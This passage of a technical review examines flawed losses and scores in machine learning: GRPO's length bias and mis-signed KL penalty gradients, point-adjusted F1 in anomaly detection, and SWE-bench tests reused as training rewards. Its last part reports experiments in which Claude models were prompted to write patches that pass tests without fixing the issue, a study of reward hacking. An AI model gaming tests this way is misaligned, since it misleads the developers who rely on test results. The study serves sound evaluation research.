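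| Answers used in training | Test | Score with length bias (%) | Score without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong only | AIME 2024 | 34.95 | 33.18 |
| Wrong only | AMC 2023 | 68.77 | 68.34 |
| Right only | AIME 2024 | 34.01 | 33.65 |
| Right only | AMC 2023 | 69.48 | 68.73 |

All four scores fell slightly. Limiting answers to 8,192 tokens gives a rough idea of how much the models relied on length. On AIME, the limit lowered the score of the model trained on wrong answers by 5.26 points with the bias and 4.90 without it. The difference is in the predicted direction but very small. This model had already learned to write long chains of reasoning before the experiment, so the bias may have had less effect than in Liu and colleagues' tests.

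Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a record for its size at the time. That score doesn't show how much the correction helped, because they also chose the prompt format and training questions carefully. The clearest benefit in their direct comparison was shorter answers, which make a model cheaper to run.

### Should every answer count equally, or every token?

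Lambert compares three ways of averaging the loss, using a 4-token answer and a 7-token answer that have the same advantage. DAPO, another 2025 method, divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the batch.

| Divisor | Weight per token, short answer | Weight per token, long answer | Total weight, short answer | Total weight, long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer's own length (GRPO) | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
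| All tokens in the batch (DAPO) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 1.27 |
| A fixed maximum of 7 (Dr. GRPO) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length. This can be defended on the grounds that users care about answers rather than tokens, so each answer should have the same total weight. Liu and colleagues argue that if the stated aim of training is to maximise expected reward, the derivation gives a sum over tokens, with no divisor that depends on the answer. A designer can choose another aim, but should state it in the paper.

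A memory setting unrelated to the training goal can also change these weights. When a batch doesn't fit in memory, programs often split it into smaller groups and add up their gradients. Lambert warns that this can reverse the balance between short and long answers. Two teams running the same loss function on different hardware could therefore optimise different objectives.

### A penalty with no effect on average

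The fault in the penalty is harder to find by reading a formula, because the code can calculate the penalty's value correctly and still push the model in the wrong direction. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(π, π_ref) = average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

over answers y written by the trained model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model drifts away. The penalty helps to preserve the variety of the model's answers and abilities it already had.

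No program can average over every possible answer, so programs estimate D from a sample. The plain estimate for one answer is k = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which equals D on average. To reduce D, training needs its gradient ∇D, which describes how D changes as the model's parameters change. A change in the parameters alters the estimate for each answer and also alters how often the model writes that answer. The gradient therefore has two parts:

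∇D = average of ∇k + average of k∇log π(y).

Standard gradient software treats the sampled answers as fixed data. If a programmer puts k directly in the loss, the software calculates only ∇k. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the consequence. The reference model doesn't change, so ∇k = ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y). Its average over the model's answers is

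Σ π(y) × ∇π(y)/π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some must lower others, and the penalty's gradient averages out to zero. The penalty therefore adds noise to training but does not, on average, move the model towards the reference model. In a small test with 100 possible answers, Tang and Munos used this gradient to try to reduce the divergence, and the divergence grew.

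### A penalty in the reversed direction

GRPO uses a variant that John Schulman, one of PPO's inventors, described in a blog post about estimating the divergence:

k′ = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1.

The ratio π_ref/π averages 1, so the extra terms average zero. The estimate remains correct and usually becomes less noisy. But the gradient of the extra terms doesn't average zero. Since ∇(π_ref/π) = −(π_ref/π)∇log π, the average of ∇k′ is

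−Σ π × (π_ref/π)∇log π = −Σ π_ref∇log π = ∇D(π_ref, π).

This is the gradient of the divergence with the two models swapped. The swapped divergence is an average over the reference model's answers, so it heavily penalises a model that stops producing answers the reference model often produces.

For example, suppose a model chooses between two words. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives the first a probability of p. The table shows how strongly each penalty pushes p back towards 0.5.

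| p | Intended penalty | Plain estimate in the loss | Schulman's variant in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.88 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0 | 49.5 |

The variant is almost the same as the intended penalty near the reference model, but more than ten times as strong further away. The push at 0.99 comes almost entirely from the second word, which the model writes only once in a hundred samples, so a small set of samples will usually miss it.

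The two penalties also lead to different final models. With the intended penalty, the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y)exp(r(y)/β), where r is the reward. With the reversed penalty, the probability is βπ_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model is right half the time, rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1. The best model then gives a wrong answer about once in 22,000 attempts under the intended penalty and about once in 21 under the reversed one.

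Tang and Munos call the variant's effect incidental. Multiplying its extra terms by any number leaves the estimate of D correct on average but scales the penalty's strength by that number. Schulman's post also describes half the square of k, which is a biased estimate of D but happens to have the right gradient. A formula's accuracy as an estimate of the divergence therefore doesn't show whether it will work as a loss. Training logs don't show this either, because both k and k′ equal the true divergence on average.

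Code that handles each token separately has a further error. An early token affects which tokens follow, and so how far those tokens depart from the reference model. A penalty calculated token by token leaves out this effect, so it gives only part of the gradient even when the formula for each token is right.

Tang and Munos name TRL and Open Instruct among the affected libraries. They find the same loss design in DeepSeek's papers on GRPO and R1, and in later work that borrowed it, including *d1*, a 2025 paper on diffusion language models. They also list a paper by Liu and colleagues, who had corrected the length bias. But that paper set the penalty's weight, β, to zero, so a fault in the penalty wouldn't have affected its results.

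Some researchers regard the reversed penalty as a legitimate design, and it can be one if a paper states it. It counts as a fault when the code doesn't match the penalty the paper states. Mu and colleagues, for example, write the penalty in the intended direction, and a reader of that formula would expect a different trained model from the one GRPO's usual code produces.

### What a correct penalty changed

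Tang and Munos first compared the penalties in ordinary training, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and mathematics problems. The intended and reversed penalties led to similar rewards for the same amount of drift. Tang and Munos suggest that the model had stayed too close to the reference for the penalty's direction to matter, as in the first row of the two-word table.

The direction mattered when they trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that it did not resemble at first. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while Schulman's variant made little progress. Versions that accounted for the effect on later tokens reduced it faster still.

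Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested a simple remedy, subtracting the plain estimate from the reward instead of adding it to the loss. The software then treats k as a fixed number and calculates k∇log π, the part of the gradient that was missing. For the plain estimate, the other part averages zero, so k∇log π is the whole correct gradient. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on mathematics with four set-ups.

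| Estimate | Where it goes | Correct gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| Plain | Loss | No | Sometimes unstable |
| Schulman's variant | Reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| Schulman's variant | Loss, as in GRPO | No | Stable |

GRPO's usual set-up trained smoothly but produced worse models. When β was 0.05, the Qwen model scored an average of 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology with the correct set-up than with the usual one. The Llama model scored 16% and 4% higher. These are relative gains, so 6% would raise a score of 50 to 53.

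This seems to conflict with Tang and Munos, who found little difference in ordinary training. But Tang and Munos compared rewards during training and calculated both penalties token by token. Shah and colleagues tested finished models and used a correct version of the penalty that includes the effect on later tokens. They also looked for an explanation in the divergence and variety of the models' outputs but found none.

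Another remedy is to drop the penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that it mainly keeps a model where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based verifier doesn't have this limit. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, stronger penalties generally lowered scores, and training without a penalty worked best in a test on predicting what code does. But they found the penalty useful when the answers came from much older versions of the model. Training could then become unstable without it, and both the correct set-up and GRPO's usual one prevented this.

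### A fault in the repair

The penalty can also stay in the loss if the code multiplies each token's estimate by the ratio ρₜ before calculating the gradient. This is called importance weighting. At the first update after the model writes an answer, every ratio is 1, so the multiplication leaves the value of the penalty unchanged. But the gradient of ρ at that point is ∇log π, so the ordinary rule for differentiating a product gives

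∇(ρk) = ∇k + k∇log π.

These are the two parts that the correct gradient needs, at least for each token taken separately.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a mistake in a correction offered by TRL, a code library that Hugging Face maintains. When a user chose to calculate ratios for whole answers, TRL replaced each token's ratio in the penalty with the average for the answer. Bajaj reports that the loss fell normally, the reward rose as expected and test scores looked plausible. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with DeepSeek's published specification, which uses a separate ratio for each token.

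The curves could look normal because the faulty and correct versions give exactly the same value at the first update, when every ratio is 1 and so is their average. Only the gradients differ. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, the average spreads the missing part k∇log π evenly over all the tokens, so the token that drifted from the reference model receives a thousandth of what it should. A programmer could have caught this by checking the gradient on a short answer with a known result, but not by watching the loss.

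Bajaj counts every GRPO run that used whole-answer ratios before the fix as affected. That is probably too many, because the mistake matters only if the penalty and its correction are both switched on. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends whole-answer ratios for reproducing GSPO, a later variant of GRPO, but that recipe sets β to zero, which switches the penalty off. Nobody knows how many runs the mistake affected or how much it harmed the models. Bajaj's formula also puts the reference model in the denominator of the ratio, where importance weighting needs the version of the model that generated the answer, so the account isn't a reliable guide to the exact code.

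TRL's mistake nearly spread to Liger-Kernel, a LinkedIn library with faster versions of common loss functions. Liger's penalty used a separate ratio for each token, while TRL, the more popular library, used one ratio for the whole answer. A contributor called Liger's version wrong because it differed from TRL's, and wrote a change to make it match.

Comparing two libraries can expose a mistake in one of them, but not a mistake they share. In February 2026, *Add vLLM importance sampling ratio support for GRPO loss* (yukiu00, 2026) fixed another missing ratio in Liger, which corrects for small differences between the program that writes the answers and the program that trains the model. Without it, Liger's gradients were about 100 times as large as those from TRL's own code, and anyone who ran both could see the difference.

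### Which corrections the libraries adopted

By late 2026, corrections for both faults were available, but often only as options. Lambert's November 2026 edition still describes division by each answer's length as standard GRPO and presents the alternatives as choices that depend on the training set-up. Copying between libraries can also spread corrections. EasyDeL, another training library, offers GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO as settings of a single loss function, and its code uses the same unusual variable name for the ratio, "coef_1", as TRL's. This suggests that one library borrowed from the other or that both had a common source.

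Shah and colleagues list the settings that give the penalty's correct gradient in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. In all three, the user has to select the plain estimate. The user also has to move the penalty to the reward in verl and SkyRL, and leave the option for a penalty in the loss off in OpenRLHF. Prime-RL, another library, appears to have removed the penalty from its loss.

The correction for differences between the writing and training programs has spread further. Lambert lists six libraries that include it: verl, TRL, OpenRLHF, SkyRL, Oat and Open Instruct. Training can become unstable without it, so developers have an obvious reason to add it. Dividing by length or reversing the penalty usually leaves training stable.

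It is harder to tell which loss the laboratories use. DeepSeek, whose papers popularised the reversed penalty, has since specified the version with a ratio for each token. GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses no penalty. A public library offers a correction as an option, but that doesn't show how many researchers use it. If a paper names only "GRPO" and the library, readers have to guess which loss its model was trained on.

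## Anomaly detection: a scoring rule under which random guessing wins

The best-known fault in time-series anomaly detection is in the evaluation score. Unlike the faulty loss functions, this score doesn't affect what a model learns, but it determines which methods look best. A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as the number of orders on a website each minute, and an anomaly is a point or stretch that departs from the usual pattern. A detector rates how unusual each point looks and raises an alarm wherever the rating passes a threshold. Since 2018, many papers have graded these alarms with a rule called point adjustment, under which random alarms can beat the best published methods.

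### Precision, recall and F1

Because anomalies are rare, the share of points that a detector labels correctly says little. If 1% of points are anomalous, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore count hits (anomalous points with an alarm), false alarms (normal points with an alarm) and misses (anomalous points without one), and compute

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

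recall = hits / (hits + misses)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of anomalous points that the detector finds. F1 is high only when both are high.

### One alarm for a whole stretch

Xu, Chen and colleagues introduced point adjustment in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications* (2018), a paper on monitoring business figures at a large internet company. They argued that the people who respond to alarms don't care about individual points, so an alarm anywhere in an anomalous stretch is good enough "if the delay is not too long". Their rule therefore counts every point in an anomalous stretch as detected if there is an alarm at any one of them. Points outside these stretches are scored as usual.

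In their example, ten minutes of data contain two anomalous stretches of three minutes each. The detector raises four alarms, two in the first stretch and two on normal points, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall 0.33. The adjustment counts the remaining point of the first stretch as detected too, which raises precision to 0.6 and recall to 0.5.

The higher recall follows from the argument about operators, but the higher precision doesn't, because two of the detector's four alarms were still false. Sørbø and Ruocco (2023), in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, identify this higher precision as the flaw in the rule and think it was unintended. The flaw gets worse as the anomalies get longer relative to the alarms. In their example, a detector raises two short alarms, one inside a long anomaly and one outside it, and gets a plain F1 of 0.17 and an adjusted F1 of 0.95.

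Xu and colleagues had some protection against this. Anomalies made up only 0.41% to 1.54% of the points in their three datasets, and Sørbø and Ruocco observe that these anomalies were very short compared with those in some datasets that later papers used. Xu and colleagues also reported the average delay before the first alarm, so readers could check the condition they attached to the rule. But the delay isn't part of the F1 formula, so a paper that adopts only the formula drops the condition.

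### What random alarms score

Suppose a detector ignores the data and raises an alarm on each point with probability q. It catches a stretch of n points, meaning that at least one alarm falls inside, with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 1%, the detector catches a stretch of 5 points 4.9% of the time and a stretch of 300 points 95.1% of the time.

In a series of 30,000 points, of which 3,000 are anomalous in ten stretches of 300, the detector raises on average 270 false alarms and 30 correct ones. Without adjustment, it has 30 hits and 2,970 misses, so precision is 0.1, recall is 0.01 and F1 is about 0.02. With adjustment, the 30 correct alarms become about 2,853 hits, because they catch an average of 95.1% of the stretches. Precision rises to 0.91, recall to 0.95 and F1 to 0.93.

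The result depends on both the length of the stretches and the share of points that are anomalous.

| Anomalous points | Length of each stretch | F1 without adjustment | F1 with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 300 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 300 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

The first row is closest to the conditions in which Xu and colleagues introduced the rule, and random guessing gains almost nothing there. The last row resembles several later benchmarks. The problem with point adjustment is thus mainly that it suited its first use but not its later ones, although its precision calculation was flawed from the start.

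### Random scores against seven published methods

In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) worked out the expected score of a random detector, then compared random scores with seven published methods on five popular datasets. SWaT and WADI come from a water-treatment plant and a water-distribution network, MSL and SMAP from spacecraft, and SMD from computer servers.

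| Dataset | Random, adjusted F1 | Best of seven methods, adjusted F1 | Random, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.218 |
| WADI | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.101 |
| MSL | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 |
| SMAP | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 |
| SMD | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 |

Random scores won on four of the five datasets. They did not win on SMD because its anomalous stretches average only about 90 points, and a detector that flags 1% of points at random catches a stretch of that length only 60% of the time.

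The plain scores in the last column are higher than the 0.02 in the worked example because researchers usually try every threshold and report the best F1. For a random score, the best plain F1 comes from flagging nearly everything. If 10% of points are anomalous, that gives a precision of 0.1, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.18.

Sørbø and Ruocco cite another paper whose experiments also showed random guessing beating the leading methods under point adjustment.

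### Who adopted the rule, and who kept it

Sørbø and Ruocco cite 16 works that used point adjustment and 14 that used plain F1. *Unsupervised anomaly detection in time-series* (Mejri, Lopez-Fuentes and colleagues, 2022) reports that the well-known detectors OmniAnomaly and USAD were among those evaluated with point adjustment, while other papers ignored it. It gives this as an example of why scores vary so much between papers. A reader who compares two columns headed "F1" may be comparing different measures.

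Nobody seems to have counted how many papers kept the rule after the criticism of 2022. *The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) comes closest, calling the rule prevalent and citing five recent studies. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) states that adjusted scores were still being reported for most methods. It reports them too, alongside plain F1, and takes other methods' results from earlier papers where it can. *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (Sarfraz et al., 2024) calls the rule flawed but includes it "for completeness".

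Practice in 2026 is mixed. In *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026), the column headed "F1" is the adjusted score, although the paper acknowledges the inflation. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) lists adjusted F1 among three widely adopted measures but notes that it can overestimate performance. *PaAno* (2026) and *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) drop the adjustment. An October survey by Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, strongly advises against the rule but finds no universally accepted standard to replace it. The criticism is widely known, and authors who keep the rule often cite the criticism themselves. They keep the rule partly to compare their results with published ones.

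The choice of score may have changed which methods researchers believe work best. Liu and Paparrizos tested 40 detectors without relying on point adjustment and found that simple statistical methods often beat neural networks. They question whether some reported advances came from better detection or just noisier output, since a noisy detector is more likely to put an alarm somewhere in each anomalous stretch. But they also cleaned the datasets and tuned all the methods in the same way, so the change in ranking can't be attributed to the score alone.

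### Replacement measures

Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter version of the rule, PA%K, which adjusts a stretch only if the detector has flagged more than K% of it. With K at 20, a detector would need to flag more than 60 points in a stretch of 300, whereas one that flags 1% of points at random averages three. The score depends on K, so *Detecting the Undetectable* computes it for every K from 0 to 100 and takes the area under the curve.

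A second approach limits how late an alarm can come. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* reports a score that counts a stretch as detected only if an alarm comes within its first few points. If the limit is five points, a random detector that fires on 1% of points catches a stretch of any length 4.9% of the time. This cuts its adjusted F1 in the worked example from 0.93 to 0.09. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) instead reduces the credit gradually as the first alarm gets later.

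Other measures redefine precision and recall. Range-based measures can account for how much of an anomaly the detector covered, which part it covered and whether it raised several alarms for one anomaly. Users can choose up to six functions, which makes these measures flexible, but scores aren't comparable between papers that use different functions. Affiliation measures use the time between alarms and anomalies, so an alarm just before an anomaly still earns credit.

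Volume under the surface, or VUS, also rewards near misses. It surrounds each anomaly with a buffer in which an alarm earns partial credit, then averages the results over all thresholds and a range of buffer lengths. One version, VUS-PR, uses precision and recall, while the other, VUS-ROC, uses recall and the share of normal points that the detector wrongly flags. Liu and Paparrizos recommend VUS-PR.

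The buffer brings back a mild form of the old problem, because a wider target is easier to hit by chance. In *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a random score averaged 0.03 on VUS-PR with no buffer and 0.16 with buffers of up to 128 points. Their alternative, AutoVUS, gave the random score 0.04. For each anomaly, it picks the buffer that most improves the detector's result over that of a random score.

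### A stress test of the replacements

Most of the evidence that these measures resist random guessing came from the people who had proposed them. Lyu tested them independently in *Did We Actually Fix It?* (July 2026). The main experiment used 250 series with one anomaly each. Detectors with no skill made 41 attempts on each series, including random noise, random walks and spikes in arbitrary places. An attempt succeeded if it reached 90% of the best score from six real detectors on the same series. Lyu called a measure gameable if attempts succeeded on at least a quarter of the series.

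| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

Point-adjusted F1 was gameable with a single attempt, but none of its replacements were, either on these series or on five other benchmarks. Affiliation F1 became gameable when Lyu kept the best of three attempts, and the ROC measures became gameable with the best of 9 to 11. With all 41 attempts, affiliation F1 did worse than point adjustment, for which the figure was about 76%.

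VUS-ROC and VUS-PR behave differently because anomalies are rare. A random score averages about 0.5 on an ordinary ROC measure, but when the series has only one anomaly, the result varies widely between attempts, and the best of many can be very high. On a precision-based measure, a random score stays close to the share of anomalous points, typically 0.34% here, so extra attempts add little. But on NAB, a benchmark where about 10% of points are anomalous, 41 attempts were enough to game VUS-PR, PA%K and range-based F1.

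Lyu's real detectors were fairly simple, but better ones could hardly have scored higher on the series where random attempts succeeded under the affiliation and ROC measures, because the simple ones already scored between 0.97 and 1 there. A more serious limit is that Lyu picked the best attempt separately for each series. A researcher who runs a method several times usually picks one run for the whole benchmark, and a random detector that is lucky on one series will be unlucky on others. The figures for repeated attempts are therefore a worst case for benchmarks with many series, but they are realistic for a benchmark with a single long series.

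### Random guessing as a test of a score

Authors can check a measure by scoring a random detector under the same conditions as their own method, including the choice of threshold and number of attempts. This is the evaluation counterpart of training with a deliberately wrong reward, but it requires no training. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran such a check on more than 20 measures in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*. They found that the measures' ability to separate real detectors from random ones differed by up to a factor of ten, and that point adjustment was among the weak ones.

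The random score can also serve as the zero point of a new scale. Researchers who compare ways of grouping data already do this with

adjusted score = (score − random score) / (best possible score − random score).

If F1 is rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1, the best published result on SMD goes from 0.944 to (0.944 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804) = 0.71. The best published result on SWaT goes from 0.935 to −1.1, because random guessing scored higher. Readers who saw the rescaled scores would immediately know that the SWaT result was no evidence of skill.

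Kim and colleagues suggest comparing the model with an untrained version of itself, which is a harder baseline to beat. An untrained network's output still depends on its input, so it can detect anomalies that are obvious from the raw measurements. If the trained model can't do better, training hasn't helped.

### Rewarding one alarm without rewarding noise

Plain F1 gives random alarms a low score, but it also gives a low score to a detector that raises one correct alarm in every anomalous stretch and no false ones. That detector may be ideal for an operator who investigates every alarm, so Xu and colleagues were right that plain F1 doesn't measure what such an operator needs.

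For cases where one warning is enough, Sørbø and Ruocco recommend an existing measure called the composite F-score. It computes recall over stretches, so one alarm is enough to find an anomaly, but it computes precision over the points the detector flagged. It then combines the two as F1 does. The three measures give these results in the worked example with ten stretches of 300 points.

| Detector | Plain F1 | Point-adjusted F1 | Composite F-score |
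|---|---|---|---|
| One correct alarm in each stretch, no false alarms | 0.007 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random alarms on 1% of points | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.18 |

Plain F1 ranks the random detector first. Point adjustment ranks the detectors correctly but gives them similar scores, and the composite score separates them clearly.

Lyu's stress test didn't include the composite score, but repeated attempts could probably inflate it too. If a series has a single anomaly covering 0.34% of its points, the highest value of a random score falls inside it 0.34% of the time. A threshold that flags only that point then gives a perfect result. With 41 attempts, at least one would give a perfect result on about 13% of such series, close to the figure for PA%K.

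Using the composite score also means assuming that an operator who gets an alarm will find the problem. Sørbø and Ruocco cite critics who doubt this when a short alarm falls within a long, subtle anomaly, and in that case PA%K may be the better choice. The composite score doesn't measure delay either, so an alarm in the last minute of a five-hour failure counts as much as one in the first. Adding a time limit to its recall would restore the condition that Xu and colleagues stated in 2018. With a limit of five points, the random detector's composite score would fall from 0.18 to 0.07. The right limit depends on how quickly an operator has to act, so it would differ between a web shop and a water plant.

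## Coding tasks: test suites that became training rewards

Point adjustment suited short anomalies but worked poorly when later papers applied it to long ones. Researchers have similarly repurposed software tests. Programmers write tests to confirm a particular fix, usually one that a colleague has also read. Researchers now use them to score patches (code changes) written by language models and to decide which patches a model should learn from.

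### How a bug report becomes a task

Most of this work builds on *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which takes its tasks from GitHub, where users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A programmer with a solution submits a proposed set of changes, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code.

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the new tests before and after applying the rest of each pull request, and kept only tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

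The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Its patch solves the task only if it passes every test, including older ones that check whether the rest of the software still works.

This procedure runs the tests only on the original code, which must fail, and on the programmer's own fix, called the reference patch, which must pass. It doesn't check whether the tests accept other correct fixes or reject incomplete ones. Many tasks also rest on little evidence, since only 40% have two or more tests that the original code fails.

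OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an early attempt to remove bad tasks. In 2024, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI released 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure for new models.

### From a score to a reward

SWE-bench came with 19,000 extra training tasks, but without the software needed to run tests on them. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) provided 2,438 tasks from 11 other projects, with the necessary software included. They reused SWE-bench's programs for extracting tasks and validating them against the reference patch, and used the programmers' tests "as reward signals".

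In the main experiment, Pan and colleagues had two commercial models attempt the tasks and kept 491 attempts that passed the tests. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate these attempts, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. This method works much like a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, because the model never learns from failed attempts.

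Pull requests with good tests are scarce, so later projects generated more of their tests and issue descriptions automatically. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) built 8,135 tasks from ordinary code changes. It generated tests for changes that had none and used a language model to write the issues, with the failing tests as a guide.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, instead planted bugs in 128 working projects. They kept the 50,137 bugs that broke at least one existing test, so the reference patch for each task removes the planted bug. They trained SWE-agent-LM-32B on 5,016 attempts that had passed the tests, and it solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, then a record for open models.

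*VerlTool* (2025) uses R2E-Gym's training tasks for reinforcement learning. An agent gets a reward of 1 if it finishes normally and passes every test, and 0 otherwise. Task sets have kept growing. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) offers 32,079 tasks from 3,617 projects in 20 programming languages, and its software filters them without manual checks.

A bad test in SWE-bench distorts a score. In these newer sets, it can also change what a model learns.

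### Which way the tests err

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour that the issue didn't mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function by a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another task, the original pull request fixed three bugs and the tests check all three, but the task description covers only one.

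Two later papers give opposite accounts of this result. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the faulty tests as ones that incorrect solutions could pass, while *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes them as tests that reject correct solutions, which are false negatives. Rajan is right, since OpenAI's heading for the finding is "Tests reject correct solutions".

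OpenAI's choice of tasks made this outcome likely. A test that accepts wrong answers makes a task easier, so such tests would seldom appear among tasks that a strong model keeps failing. The choice also means that the 59.4% rate can't be extended to the 362 tasks OpenAI did not audit. It amounts to 82 of the 138 audited tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found faults in 200 tasks, while a separate group of engineers found them in 249. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the first review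 and 9.4% according to the engineers. Most of the other faults cause the tests to reject correct answers.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then reviewed all 731 tasks. They repaired 391 and discarded 89. They counted each of these 480 tasks once, under the fault that their main change addressed.

| Fault | Usual effect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | Rejects right answers | 119 | 22 |
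| Instructions contradict the tests | Rejects right answers | 10 | 5 |
| Faulty grading software or setup | Rejects right answers | 228 | 19 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | Makes the task too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Accepts wrong answers | 1 | 33 |
| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |

Some of the 480 tasks may never have given a wrong grade, because in 223 of them the only specific change was to the grading files, often to run fewer irrelevant tests. Even without the row for grading software, faults that reject right answers outnumber those that make tasks too easy or accept wrong answers by 156 to 56.

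Most of the faults that people have found in these benchmarks make tests reject correct answers. This doesn't prove that tests rarely accept wrong ones, because developers have much more reason to examine a test when a strong model fails it than when the model passes.

### Wrong patches that pass

Rajan asked a language model to write patches that would pass a task's tests without solving the issue. The model wrote up to three patches for each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from the astronomy library Astropy and the web framework Django. For each task, Rajan gave it the issue, the tests that the original code fails and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, labelled as the fix to avoid.

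| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch unlike the reference | Tasks where the difference affects a case stated in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference patch, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rates depend on the attacker as well as the tests, and might be higher with a stronger attacker. A model in training doesn't have access to the reference patch, so the last row is closer to training conditions, although the model gets many more attempts during training.

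Correct and incorrect patches can both pass the tests, so Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference, first as text and then by running both. To run them, a model wrote a small program that called the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs. A patch counted as different if any of its results differed from the reference's.

This comparison lowered the first figure in the table. Without it, 14 tasks (28.6%) would have seemed to accept wrong patches, but on three of them the attacker had passed only by writing essentially the reference patch. The first version of Rajan's paper, from June 2026, gave the higher figure, and later work still quotes a range of 25–28.5%.

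The problem is worse when the attacker can't see the reference patch it is supposed to avoid. Sonnet 5.5 wrote that patch in 31% of its passing attempts when it hadn't seen any of it, compared with 4% when it had seen part of it. When a bug is small, the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one. The model may also have remembered the patch, since OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce reference patches or exact details of the problem text for some Verified tasks.

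A patch that differs from the reference isn't necessarily wrong either. If an issue asks for a function to reject negative prices, a patch that still accepts −5 fails on a case the issue describes, but one that rejects it with a differently worded error message may be as good as the reference. This is why the last column of the table is stricter.

Rajan also examined whether weak tests had raised published scores. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, the solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could cheat on than on other tasks of the same difficulty. But the gap was almost as large for all the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass by any means, including with a correct patch. When Rajan combined three runs of the attack, some evidence remained that weak tests had an effect (p = 0.014), which Rajan calls "real but modest".

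### Wrong fixes in published training data

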